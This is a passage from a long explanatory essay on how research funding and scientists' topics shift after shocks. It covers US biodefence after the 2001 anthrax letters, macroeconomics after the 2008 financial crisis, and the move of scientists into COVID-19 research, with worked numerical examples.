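NIAID itself relabelled some research. It had paid for studies of anthrax and plague out of its general microbiology budget, and after 2003 it charged many of them to biodefence. This freed money for other microbes, so part of the growth in biodefence funding supported microbiology in general. The official list of threats also grew to more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and *Salmonella*. A scientist who studied food poisoning could therefore receive biodefence money without switching to a different bacterium. The signatories had named tuberculosis and *Salmonella* infections among the diseases that deserved more attention.

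Sell and Watson estimated that federal agencies spent or requested $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence between 2001 and 2014. About 82% of this money was for programmes that also had other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for disasters.

Scientists who did switch organisms were at a scientific disadvantage. Mike the Mad Biologist (2006), in *Microbiologists Overwhelmingly Oppose Bioterrorism Funding*, complained that most "bioterrorism" research was basic research on organisms that biologists knew less well. Researchers can use decades of earlier results and techniques when they study a familiar species, but may have to repeat much of that work on an unfamiliar pathogen before they can ask anything new. The blog's argument is less persuasive for projects that need the pathogen itself, such as tests of an anthrax treatment.

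### What the programme produced

NIAID (2003) claimed "tremendous progress" two years after the letters, although much of its new money had just arrived. Its early results included a comparison of the genomes of anthrax samples from the victims and a search for compounds that act against smallpox and related viruses.

Products took longer, but by 2013 BioShield had bought a vaccine and antiviral drugs for smallpox, treatments for anthrax, and an antitoxin for botulism. Nobody has attacked the United States with smallpox or anthrax on a large scale since, so most of these products have never been used in the kind of emergency the government bought them for.

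The smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a related disease, and health authorities used it when mpox spread around the world in 2022. But in trials that reported in 2024, the smallpox drug tecovirimat did not clear mpox lesions faster than a placebo. These results partly support Fauci's argument that biodefence research would also help against natural diseases, but they don't show whether NIAID would have saved more lives by spending the same money directly on those diseases.

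### The FBI's suspect

The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. He had nothing to do with the letters, and the government paid him about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same laboratory who had helped the FBI examine samples. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and named him as the sole attacker.

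The case against Ivins relied on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask in his care, and on the long hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night. The proposed motive was that his vaccine work was in trouble and an attack would make it important again. If this is right, Ivins wanted the kind of change in funding that followed.

No court tested the evidence. A National Research Council panel reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask but could not prove it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised how the FBI had checked its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores unnoticed.

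These doubts are more about Ivins's guilt than about whether the anthrax came from a laboratory. The letters contained a strain that American defence laboratories used in research, so somebody with access to a laboratory is a likely suspect even if Ivins was innocent.

### More people with access

The government built more laboratories in response to the attack, which had probably come from a laboratory itself. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress reported that about 400 American facilities and nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Nobody knows exactly how much these numbers had grown, because facilities did not have to register every collection of such agents until a 2002 law required it.

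Suppose that one authorised person in 100,000 deliberately misuses a pathogen each year. The chance of at least one case in a given year would be about 1.5% with 1,500 authorised people and about 14% with 15,000. The real rate is unknown, and it may have fallen since the 2002 law introduced security checks on people who handle listed agents. Vaccines and treatments also reduce the harm an attack would do.

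Laboratories also have accidents. In 2004 three researchers at Boston University caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease on the official list of threats, from a sample they believed was harmless. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, and the university did not report the infection promptly. Neither incident caused an outbreak.

Little of the new money went towards preventing attacks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, estimated that spending on stopping people from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons would total $874 million by 2008, less than 2% of the amount for biodefence research and development. Most of this money paid for work abroad, mainly in the former Soviet Union, and that work could not have stopped the letters if they came from Fort Detrick.

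Biodefence may still have made the country safer overall. The danger from the research is easier to identify than the benefit, since a vaccine may deter an attack without anyone knowing. But any estimate of a new laboratory's benefit should also consider how many people will have access to it.

### Experiments that make viruses more transmissible

In 2011 the dispute moved from who could handle dangerous pathogens to which experiments scientists should do. Two teams with NIH funding, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The virus rarely infects humans, but it has killed about half of the people with confirmed cases.

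A federal advisory board on biosecurity, which first met in 2005, asked the journals to leave out details that might help someone copy the work. It changed its advice in 2012 after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the results, and both journals published the research. Scrip's *US biomedical research chiefs defend 'open' H5N1 data* reported that Fauci and the NIH's director, Francis Collins, defended the decision to fund it.

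Supporters argued that the experiments showed which changes to look for in wild viruses and gave governments a reason to prepare vaccines. Critics replied that health agencies could rarely act on such information, and that an escaped virus might start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent. The two sides also disagreed about how often laboratories have serious accidents, and there were too few reliable records to settle the question.

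In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 but required extra review of such experiments. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy. The White House was still finalising it in early 2026, according to *Congress Forces NIH to Reverse Policy*, an article in The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter critical of Fauci. The NIH meanwhile moved to close a group of centres for research on emerging diseases because it considered them unsafe, but Congress then required the agency to spend $18.2 million on such centres.

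### The programme in 2025 and 2026

NIAID still spends heavily on biodefence, although its leaders no longer want to use the word. In February 2026, *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom) relayed a *Nature* report that staff had been told to delete both terms. At the time, about a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget, or $2.2 billion, went to research on dangerous pathogens, emerging infections, and chemical and radiation threats. That category is broader than the one in the earlier table, so the two amounts are not directly comparable.

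The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, also told senators in May that NIAID would concentrate on "diseases and conditions that people actually have", according to HealthDay's *Acting NIAID Chief Steps Down Amid Ebola, Hantavirus Concerns* (2026). The institute's acting head had just left. Senator Patty Murray said she had heard that at least eight of its ten most senior officials were no longer in their posts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*.

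In September 2026 Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, accused defence officials of trying to divert billions of dollars from the NIH (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds*, 2026). She was referring to an agreement between NIAID and the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. A government spokesperson said the agreement would help agencies respond together to emergencies such as Ebola (Common Dreams, *'Outrageous': Pentagon Secretly Working to Divert Billions From National Institutes of Health*). In 2005 NIAID had warned that if the biodefence money had gone to another department, that department might not have supported university microbiologists.

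The Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* lets it use NIH money to award contracts and grants for drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment. The NIH makes the final decision on products for civilians, and the department decides on products for soldiers. The agreement sets no limit on the total, but the NIH must place an order for each transfer, and either side can withdraw with 180 days' notice.

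## The financial crisis of 2008: what economists changed and what they kept

On September 15, 2008, the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Banks in many countries became afraid to lend to each other, and the world entered its worst recession since the 1930s. Queen Elizabeth II asked economists at the London School of Economics why nobody had seen the crisis coming. The British Academy blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" (Baccini, Barabesi and Debernardi, 2025, *Exploring the Shape of Economics*).

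Much of the criticism fell on macroeconomists, who study growth, inflation and unemployment in whole economies. They quickly changed what they wrote about, but it is less clear how much they changed their methods. Economists still disagree about whether the methods needed to change.

### What the leading models left out

Before the crisis, graduate students learned macroeconomics from the New Keynesian DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model, which *Rebuilding the Benchmark Macroeconomic Model* (Vines and Wills, 2017) calls the benchmark of the time. In a DSGE model, households and firms plan ahead, random events disturb the economy, and all markets adjust together. "New Keynesian" means that firms change their prices slowly, which allows the central bank to affect output by changing the interest rate.

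The blog post *Repairing Macroeconomics* points out that the standard version had only one interest rate, at which everyone could borrow as much as they wanted. Nobody defaulted. Banks therefore had no real role, since savers might as well have lent directly to borrowers. Some economists, including Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank during the crisis, had built models in which firms with weak finances paid more to borrow. These models mostly covered the borrowers' finances and included little about the banks' own.

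To see why a bank's finances matter, suppose it owns loans and securities worth 100. Its shareholders provided 4, which is its capital, and it borrowed the other 96.

| | At the start | Assets lose 1% | Assets lose 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| Debts | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Capital | 4 | 3 | −1 |

If the assets lose 5% of their value, the bank owes more than it owns and fails. A bank with 10 of capital would survive the same loss with 5 left.

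Even a 1% loss can force a bank to sell about a quarter of its assets. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 4 has assets worth 25 times its capital. If it loses 1, its remaining capital of 3 supports only 75 of assets at the same ratio, so it has to sell 24. If many banks sell similar assets at once, prices fall further, and banks that made few bad loans also lose money.

Losses also spread through loans between banks. Suppose a second bank of the same size has lent 5 to the one that failed. If the failed bank's assets are sold in a hurry for only 80, its creditors get back 83% of what they lent. The second bank loses about 0.8, or a fifth of its capital. Its lenders may then refuse to renew their loans because they can't tell how much more it will lose.

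In a model without banks or default, a 5% fall in the value of some assets makes their owners slightly poorer, so they spend a little less. The model cannot produce a chain of forced sales and failures.

Economists could have seen how little capital banks held. Simon Wren-Lewis, in *Crisis, what crisis?* (2012), wrote that the figures on bank borrowing already existed but too few people looked at them. He blamed theories from financial economics more than traditional macroeconomics. David Colander and colleagues, in *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* (2009), blamed the models themselves for leaving out forces that drive real markets. Wren-Lewis's account implies that economists needed to study neglected subjects, and Colander's implies that they also needed different methods.

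### How quickly the topics changed

Levy, Mayer and Raviv, in *Economists in the 2008 financial crisis*, measured how research topics changed across 14,270 working papers published from 1999 to 2016 by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of mostly American economists. Economists circulate working papers before journals review them, so new interests appear in them early.

In their summary for VoxEU, a website on economic research, Levy and his colleagues report the share of papers that mentioned a crisis in their first five paragraphs. It was 6–7% in 2006 and 2007, rose to 13.8% in 2009 and 17.8% in 2011, then fell to about 12–14% in 2015 and 2016.

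The later figures are about twice the level just before the crisis, but in 1999, soon after the Asian financial crisis, 10% of papers mentioned a crisis. Part of the increase therefore comes from starting the comparison in unusually quiet years. The count also includes papers that mentioned the crisis only to explain why their subject mattered, which can be a form of relabelling.

Before the 2008 crisis, some of the NBER's research groups wrote about crises far more than others. From 1999 to 2007, nearly 30% of the international finance group's papers mentioned them. In 2007, only 1 of 92 papers on asset pricing and 4 of 86 on corporate finance did. Economists who studied crises had concentrated on international ones, often in poorer countries, while specialists in stock prices and company finance had hardly considered that a crisis could happen. After 2008, the number of crisis papers more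 than quadrupled in asset pricing and more than tripled in corporate finance.

Levy and his colleagues also used an algorithm to group words that often occur together into topics, and ranked 500 of these topics by how much attention they received. One topic covered repo, which is short-term borrowing against securities, and securitisation, which turns loans into securities that investors can trade. It rose from 423rd place in 2008 to 40th in 2009 and 29th in 2012, but attention fell sharply from 2013. Interest in the recession's wider effects lasted longer and was still growing between 2013 and 2016.

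Some older topics became less popular. Research on "sudden stops", in which foreign money abruptly stops flowing into a country, fell from 32nd place in 2004 to 477th in 2009. Levy and his colleagues conclude that economists dropped less urgent subjects to study the new crisis. The fall fits that conclusion, but some of it probably came before the shock, because the comparison begins four years before Lehman failed and interest in crises had been declining since 1999.

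*The Focus of Academic Economics* (Aigner, Aistleitner and colleagues, 2018) found a smaller change in the wider literature. From a collection of 443,424 journal articles, it compared those published in 2001–2006 with those published in 2008–2013. Authors listed "financial crisis" as a keyword in about one article in 500 before the crisis and about one in 125 afterwards, which moved it from 132nd to around 12th among keywords.

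Few other keywords changed much. Thirteen of the 15 most common keywords before the crisis were still in the top 15 afterwards, and the correlation between all keywords' shares in the two periods was 0.92. Three terms, "financial crisis", "liquidity" and "monetary policy", accounted for most of the increased attention to finance. The keyword comparison left out several leading journals, including the *American Economic Review*, because their records contained no keywords.

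### Methods and leading authors

An economist can switch to a new topic and keep the same methods. Someone who has spent ten years building DSGE models can add a bank to one of them much faster than they can learn another approach. Myers found that scientists prefer to stay close to their earlier work, so we would expect this kind of change first.

The best evidence on methods comes from Glandon, Kuttner and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Research, Present and Past*. They classified by hand 1,894 macroeconomics articles published in ten leading journals in nine years between 1980 and 2018. They report in the working-paper version that nearly half of the articles from 2016–2018 included a financial sector or financial frictions, which are obstacles to lending such as a borrower's inability to prove that he can repay. Such research grew markedly in the ten years after the crisis, though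 attention to finance had begun to rise well before it.

The use of DSGE and similar models also continued to grow, and most articles in the specialist macroeconomics journals came to use them. A decade earlier, most of these models had treated all households as a single typical one, but by 2016–2018 nearly a third of the articles using DSGE models included different kinds of household or firm. This matters for the study of crises because a fall in house prices does more damage to a family with a large mortgage than to one that owns its home outright. Economists had also been using more data on individual households and firms, a change that began long before 2008.

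These findings suggest that economists repaired their main method and kept using it. Citation counts add little to this evidence. According to *Publish and Perish* (2019), the main New Keynesian DSGE works still received about 400 citations a year each in the 2010s. A 1982 article by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott received about as many, although economists now rarely use its original type of model. A high count may show only that authors still cite a work as the origin of their approach.

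Aigner and colleagues looked for new leading authors by comparing the roughly 400 most-cited papers in each period. They found 251 papers on both lists. Harvard, MIT and the University of Chicago accounted for more than a fifth of the top papers both before and after the crisis. Only four papers on the later list had been published since the crisis began, and two of these dealt with finance or the crisis. New papers need years to collect citations, but extending the period to 2015 added none that dealt directly with the crisis.

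Aigner and colleagues did not compare two earlier periods in the same way, so their results don't show whether the crisis changed turnover among the most-cited papers. If 62% of these papers normally remain on the list from one period to the next, the crisis made no difference, but if 80% normally remain, more old papers than usual dropped off. Their claim that the Great Depression changed economics much more than the 2008 crisis did relies on historical accounts, because the articles they studied begin in 1956.

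Aigner and colleagues also argue that economists treated the crisis as an outside shock, a sudden shortage of ready money in otherwise efficient markets. This does not quite fit one of their main examples, an article by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen that describes a spiral within the financial system, in which falling prices force investors to sell and their sales push prices down further. Aigner and colleagues are more convincing when they note that the most prominent papers paid little attention to inequality, private debt or the loosening of financial regulation.

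To study the social structure of economics, Baccini and colleagues measured how far journals shared editors, authors and cited references, and how similar their abstracts were, in 2006, 2012 and 2019. They combined the four measures into one network for each year. The correlation between the 2006 and 2019 networks was 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Editors had the strongest independent influence on the network in 2012 and 2019, and Baccini and colleagues suggest that editors preserve the discipline's hierarchy by choosing what to publish.

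It is unclear how much change this method could have detected. The combined networks closely follow the overlaps of editors and authors but are only weakly related to the content of abstracts, so they could stay the same while economists wrote about very different things. The correlation measure can also come close to 1 for unrelated data with very many dimensions, so a comparison with shuffled networks would help. The results also do not show that the same people remained in charge, because Baccini and colleagues could not calculate precisely from their data how many editors had been replaced.

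Critics quoted by Knowledge at Wharton complained that economists ignored what psychologists and sociologists knew about irrational behaviour. Nuclear regulators brought in specialists on human behaviour after Three Mile Island, but there is little sign that economists opened up to outsiders as much. Research cited by Baccini and colleagues found that economists had been drawing more on other disciplines since about 1990, well before the crisis, but that economics was still among the least interdisciplinary social sciences. The leading economics journals had done little to change this.

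### New money and new institutions

The crisis brought economists far less funding than microbiologists received after the anthrax letters. The best-known new private funder was the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), which the financier George Soros founded in 2009 with a pledge of $50 million. INET wanted economics to change, and it supports economists who question the standard approach. It also paid for part of the study by Aigner and colleagues, which examined whether economics had changed.

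In 2010 Congress created the Office of Financial Research inside the US Treasury to collect data on financial risks and study them. Before the crisis, no regulator could see lending among large firms across the whole financial system. Fees on large financial companies paid for the office, whose budget reached about $100 million a year. The first Trump administration cut the office's staff by about a third, even though the fees meant it did not have to compete for funding from Congress each year.

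Central banks probably changed more than universities did. They could assign their own economists to the subject and give them confidential data on individual banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tested the 19 largest American banking companies and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

A stress test of this kind starts with an imagined recession, with rising unemployment and falling house prices. Economists estimate how much each bank would lose on its loans and subtract the loss from its capital. The bank in the earlier example would fail a test with losses of 5%, and would need 5 in new capital to restore its original position. The first tests treated each bank separately, which left out contagion. Researchers later tried to include forced sales and loans between banks.

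Others developed measures of systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system will bring down the rest. One measure estimates how much larger the losses of the whole system become when a particular bank is in distress. Another combines 15 signs of stress in European markets into a single index. Levy and his colleagues found that the share of NBER papers about crises closely followed this index with a two-year delay.

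Regulators also raised the amount of capital that banks must hold. Basel III, the set of international rules agreed in 2010, requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total assets. The bank with 4 of capital and 100 of assets would still meet that minimum, although other rules require more capital for riskier assets.

Much of this work appeared in central bank reports, so studies of academic journals will miss some of the change. Regulators can use a stress test without a complete theory of the economy, which may explain why central banks changed faster than textbooks did.

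### Was adding finance the right repair?

Paul Romer's *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016) is the best-known attack on the DSGE approach since the crisis. Romer argued that macroeconomics had been getting worse for more than three decades, so the decline he described began long before the crisis. He did not measure what economists had changed since 2008, and he admitted that his view was far more pessimistic than most.

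Romer mainly criticized the core that DSGE models inherited from Kydland and Prescott, who explained recessions by sudden falls in productivity. Nobody could say what these falls were, so Romer compared them to phlogiston, an imaginary substance that chemists once used to explain fire. Later economists added slowly changing prices and more unexplained shocks. In one leading model of this type, by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, monetary policy shocks accounted for only a small part of the ups and downs in output.

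Romer thought recent history refuted this. After Paul Volcker took charge of the Federal Reserve in 1979, the Fed raised the inflation-adjusted interest rate from about zero to 5%. Two recessions followed, unemployment reached 10.8%, and inflation fell. But the result Romer attacked is narrower than it sounds, because a "shock" in these models means only an unexpected departure from the central bank's usual behaviour.

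His criticism of how economists estimate the models is more relevant to the repair. For example, economists cannot tell from wages and working hours alone how far employers would cut hours if wages rose, because both employers' and workers' choices affect the data. Economists call this the identification problem, and it gets worse as a model grows. In a simple model with m variables, each variable can depend on all the others and has its own constant, so there are m² unknown numbers. The averages in the data provide only m equations. A model with seven variables has 49 unknowns and 7 equations, so economists must obtain the other 42 numbers from other evidence or assume them.

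By the same formula, adding three financial variables to that model would raise the shortfall from 42 to 90. Romer's count is deliberately simple and ignores the information in how variables depend on their own past. Even so, it shows that adding banks to a model may make it more realistic but harder to test. Glandon and colleagues' findings give his concern some support. Only 10% of the articles they examined from 2016–2018 set out to test whether a theory was true. Many more adjusted a model until it reproduced selected features of the data.

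Defenders reply that Romer describes an outdated field. In *Is Something Really Wrong with Macroeconomics?*, Ricardo Reis (2017) described the work of eight macroeconomists who had recently finished their doctorates. One studied how bad news about Italian government debt affected the country's banks. Another asked why shareholders are slow to put new capital into banks after large losses, and a third used mortgage data to show that interest rates mainly affect younger people's spending. One of the eight had even developed a method for dealing with weak identification.

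These examples show that talented newcomers could work on banks and find good jobs. But they do not show what most macroeconomists were doing, because journal editors had picked these newcomers as some of the most exciting candidates of their years. Reis also found a similar variety of work in one issue of the field's leading journal, which supports his case slightly.

Other economists accepted much of the criticism but wanted to keep the framework. David Vines and Samuel Wills asked leading macroeconomists how to rebuild the benchmark model, and published the answers in a special issue of a journal, *Rebuilding macroeconomic theory* (2018). They recommended four changes:

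- give financial frictions a central place;
- relax the assumption that people forecast the future as well as the model allows;
- include different kinds of household and firm;
- base the model on more realistic accounts of how people and firms behave.

Vines and Wills expected economics to evolve into a more open discipline and ruled out a change of paradigm. Economists had already started on two of the four changes, since journals were publishing more work on financial frictions and differences between households.

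Wren-Lewis, who contributed to the project, thought the problem went deeper. In *Why the microfoundations hegemony holds back macroeconomic progress* (2018), he objected to the dominance of models that derive every relationship from the choices of individual households and firms. If journals insist on such models, economists who notice a link between lending and spending in the data can't publish a model that uses the link until a theory of individual behaviour explains it. Martin Sandbu, a *Financial Times* columnist, took a position between the two. According to Bruegel's *Did Economics Fail?* (2018), he thought economists could loosen the DSGE approach enough to accommodate many different assumptions.

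Two years later, in *The rebuilding macroeconomic theory project part II* (2020), Vines and Wills themselves wanted a larger change. They wrote that the benchmark model had captured neither the approach to the 2008 crisis nor the slow recovery. They proposed a new paradigm based on multiple equilibria, in which the same economy can settle into more than one lasting state. Bank runs are an example. A bank survives if depositors trust it and leave their money there, but it fails if they all expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Vines and Wills suggested that economists begin with small models of such mechanisms and then build them into larger DSGE models.

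## COVID-19, 2020: how scientists moved to a new subject, and at what cost

In December 2019, people in Wuhan, China, began falling ill with an unexplained pneumonia. Scientists traced it to a new coronavirus, which had reached more than 170 countries by the end of March 2020. Physicists, engineers, neuroscientists and economists all began working on the disease that year, whereas after the financial crisis economists had mostly taken up a new topic within their own field.

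### What was already under way

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome ten days after the first reported cases, and the American company Moderna began testing a vaccine in people 66 days later. Ed Yong described the earlier work that made this speed possible in an article for *The Atlantic*, republished by Route Fifty. Vaccine developers had spent a decade on platforms, standard delivery systems that can carry material from different viruses. Moderna and its rivals Pfizer and BioNTech used a platform based on mRNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, so they only had to add instructions for a fragment of the new virus.

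Biologists had also begun to post preprints, papers that anyone can read before other scientists have reviewed them. The medical preprint website medRxiv held about 1,000 at the start of 2020 and more than 12,000 by the end of October.

Coronavirus specialists were harder to find because interest in these viruses had faded after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Lisa Gralinski of the University of North Carolina told Yong that a year earlier she still had to explain why she studied them. Work on the live virus also requires secure laboratories, and the United States had only an estimated 200. Most newcomers therefore worked on questions they could study without handling the virus.

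### How many scientists moved

By late 2020, PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, listed more than 74,000 papers on COVID-19 and only 9,700 on Ebola, which scientists had discovered in 1976. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had received 30,000 submissions by September, more than twice its total for all of 2019.

*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis et al., 2021) found about 210,000 publications on COVID-19 between January 2020 and August 2021, written by some 720,000 people. These made up 3.7% of all publications for that period in Scopus, a database covering all of science. Specialists in all 174 subfields studied published on COVID-19, and in 109 of those subfields at least a tenth of the most influential active authors did so.

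A survey gave a higher figure. Kyle Myers, who had earlier measured what it costs to steer scientists with grants, worked with a team to survey 2,500 researchers in the United States, Canada and Europe. About 32% said they had shifted their focus towards the pandemic. Both results can be true, because a researcher who spent a few weeks on a COVID-19 paper and then returned to other work would count as having shifted. The number of authors also includes many people who contributed to only one paper.

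The scientists who moved first already worked on related subjects. Lauren Gardner, an engineering professor at Johns Hopkins University, had studied dengue and Zika. She and a student built an online map of cases in one night and released it on January 22. Others found a connection to their own work later. Michael Johnson of the University of Arizona studied how copper poisons bacteria, and he shifted part of his work to the virus when he learned that it survives for less time on copper than on other surfaces.

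### Closed laboratories and cancelled competitions

Money was only one of the pressures on researchers. On March 13, Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize later that year for gene editing, agreed with colleagues at her institute in California to pause most of their projects. They turned some of their laboratory space into a testing centre. Four days later, the University of Toronto restricted work in its laboratories to COVID-19 and urgent projects. Scientists there had to stop other experiments, even if they had grants for them.

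Canada's main funder of health research, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, cancelled its spring competition for project grants after applicants had submitted their proposals. According to Healthy Debate, applicants could ask to enter the autumn round instead, but the cancellation was especially hard on early-career researchers, who received no comments on their proposals and no money to cover the gap. Meanwhile, federal and provincial agencies moved C$54.2 million into a rapid competition for COVID-19 research.

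The United States provided much more new money. Congress gave the NIH nearly $3.6 billion for the pandemic. It also gave the National Science Foundation $75 million for quick studies, and the foundation awarded this money first come, first served. Cassidy Sugimoto, who worked there at the time, said this favoured people who knew the system and could act fast.

Women were less able to switch to COVID-19 research, partly because they did more of the childcare when schools closed. Their research hours fell by nine percentage points more than men's. The share of COVID-19 papers with a woman as first author was 19% lower than the share for papers in the same journals a year earlier.

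### The pivot penalty

Scientists who move to a distant subject give up some of the advantage of what they already know. Hill, Yin, Stein, Wang, Jones and a colleague measured the loss in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), using millions of papers and patents. They judged a scientist's subject by the journals that he or she cites. For each new paper, they counted the references to each journal and compared the pattern with the references in the author's work over the previous three years:

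distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A lists the counts for the earlier work, and B lists those for the new paper. A · B is the total after multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding up the results. |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in A. The distance is 0 when the two patterns are the same and 1 when they have no journal in common.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited a bacteriology journal 30 times and a chemistry journal 40 times, but never cited a virology journal. Her next paper cites the bacteriology journal 3 times and the virology journal 4 times.

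- A · B = (30 × 3) + (40 × 0) + (0 × 4) = 90.
- |A| = √(30² + 40²) = 50, and |B| = √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The distance is 1 − 90/250 = 0.64, which is a large pivot.

If she had cited the bacteriology journal 4 times and the chemistry journal 3 times, the distance would have been only 0.04. The measure can therefore help distinguish a real pivot from relabelling. A scientist who adds "COVID-19" to the title of an otherwise unchanged project will cite mostly the same journals as before, so the distance will be small. But the measure can exaggerate a move when a scientist applies a familiar technique to a new disease and cites unfamiliar journals only for background.

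Hill and colleagues found that about 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of the most distant papers. This gap appeared in nearly every field, among young and experienced researchers, and with or without a grant. It has grown over the past five decades.

Some scientists may change subject because their old work was going badly, and weaker scientists would have written less-cited papers anyway. To account for this, Hill and colleagues studied scientists who had built on someone else's research before a journal retracted it. The retraction pushed them towards other subjects for a reason unrelated to their ability, and the citation penalty still appeared.

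The pandemic provided a second test because it drew scientists into a new subject. Those who wrote about COVID-19 moved unusually far from their previous research. COVID-19 papers received more attention on average than other papers, but among COVID-19 papers, those by scientists who had moved further from their previous research received less. Interest in the disease could therefore hide this penalty from scientists who compared their COVID-19 papers with their own earlier work.

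Research using other measures mostly agrees. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* followed the same researchers over time and found that their papers received about 26% more citations when the researchers were one standard deviation more specialised. The advantage was smaller for experienced researchers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others in the first twelve years of their careers, but more than others after that. This is only a correlation, and young scientists may switch often because their earlier projects failed.

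Yong's examples suggest how the penalty arises. In March 2020 a preprint reported fewer COVID-19 deaths in countries that vaccinate everyone against tuberculosis. Epidemiologists know that comparisons between countries are weak evidence about individuals, but more than 70 news outlets covered the paper and dozens of inexperienced teams copied the method. Other newcomers repeated old work. Linsey Marr, who studied airborne viruses at Virginia Tech before the pandemic, pointed out that a new study using lasers to show that speech releases tiny droplets had confirmed a result from 1946. She could name only one paper from that year that had taught her something when Yong asked.

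But citations are an imperfect measure of value in an emergency, because a model that helps one hospital plan its beds may save lives and never be cited. Specialists can also share a mistaken belief. Since the 1930s, many had believed that respiratory viruses spread mainly in large droplets that soon fall to the ground. Researchers such as Marr, who approached the question through the physics of air, helped change their minds.

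### More trials than the market would support

Drug companies usually put more effort into diseases with larger markets. Agarwal and Gaulé (2022), in *What drives innovation? Lessons from COVID-19 R&D*, estimated this relationship from clinical trials for the deadliest diseases. They found an elasticity of about one half, so a 10% larger market goes with about 5% more trials, and a market four times as large goes with about twice as many.

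By that rule, COVID-19 had 7 to 20 times as many trials as its market would justify. Profit can explain only part of the response, and public research institutions ran about 70% of the trials. Agarwal and Gaulé also found that the number of new trials for all diseases rose by 38% in 2020, with little sign that COVID-19 trials had crowded out trials for other diseases.

Many of the additional trials were of little use. At least 227 tested hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, and most were too small to give a clear answer. Britain instead enrolled more than 17,600 patients at 176 institutions in a single study called Recovery. It showed that hydroxychloroquine did not help and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. British researchers could find patients through the National Health Service, whereas American hospitals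 started many separate trials and coordinated them late.

### What other research lost

In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2022) examined how work on COVID-19 displaced other research. Librarians label each paper in PubMed with standard subject terms. Using these labels on 3.6 million papers, they compared output on subjects related to COVID-19 with output on unrelated subjects before and after the outbreak. Output on related subjects rose to about 6.5 times its earlier level. Output on unrelated subjects fell by 10–12%, or by 16–19% when they gave more weight to papers in influential journals. Publications reporting clinical trials fell by 24%.

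These losses do not necessarily contradict Agarwal and Gaulé, because the two studies measured different things. Agarwal and Gaulé counted trials that researchers started, many of which may have stalled later. According to Yong, about 80% of American trials unrelated to COVID-19 stopped or were interrupted because hospitals were overwhelmed and volunteers stayed at home. A stalled trial is still included in the count of new trials, but its results may not appear in journals for years.

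Only part of the fall in publications came from COVID-19 research displacing other work. Some scientists moved to studying COVID-19, and journals gave papers on the pandemic priority over others. But many laboratories would have produced less even if nobody had changed subject, because their universities had closed.

Displacement is easier to see in research on tuberculosis, which was killing about 1.5 million people a year. Madhukar Pai of McGill University said that none of his tuberculosis colleagues had moved to Ebola or Zika during those outbreaks, but half had moved to COVID-19. Tuberculosis specialists understand lung infections, so COVID-19 was close to their existing work. Fields that study the diseases most similar to a new threat are likely to lose the most researchers to it.

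### Measuring surges with outbreak alerts

COVID-19 is a single event, and it closed laboratories while it attracted scientists. *(How) Do Health Shocks Reallocate Research Direction?* (Zhou, Garg and Fetzer, 2026) examines how research responds to outbreaks in general. It compares 3,134 public alert pages from the World Health Organization, dated 1996 to 2025, with about 308,000 papers from general medical journals. A language model identified the diseases and countries that each alert and paper concerned. The analysis covers 204 countries and territories between 1990 and 2021.

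The design is an event study, which lines up many events by date and compares the years before each one with the years after. It also uses cases without an alert to account for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a country published 10 papers a year on dengue before an alert and 15 a year afterwards, while output in similar cases without an alert rose from 10 to 12. The method would attribute three of the five extra papers to the alert. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using periods of two, three and four years before and after each alert.

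Alerts led to rapid, statistically significant increases in research, both in the affected country and worldwide. In *Geography of Medical Knowledge*, a summary of the project, Zhou and colleagues report that research surged most after alerts for COVID-19, Ebola and Zika. The surges were smaller and shorter for malaria and diarrhoeal diseases, which are always present in many countries. Responses were much stronger in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

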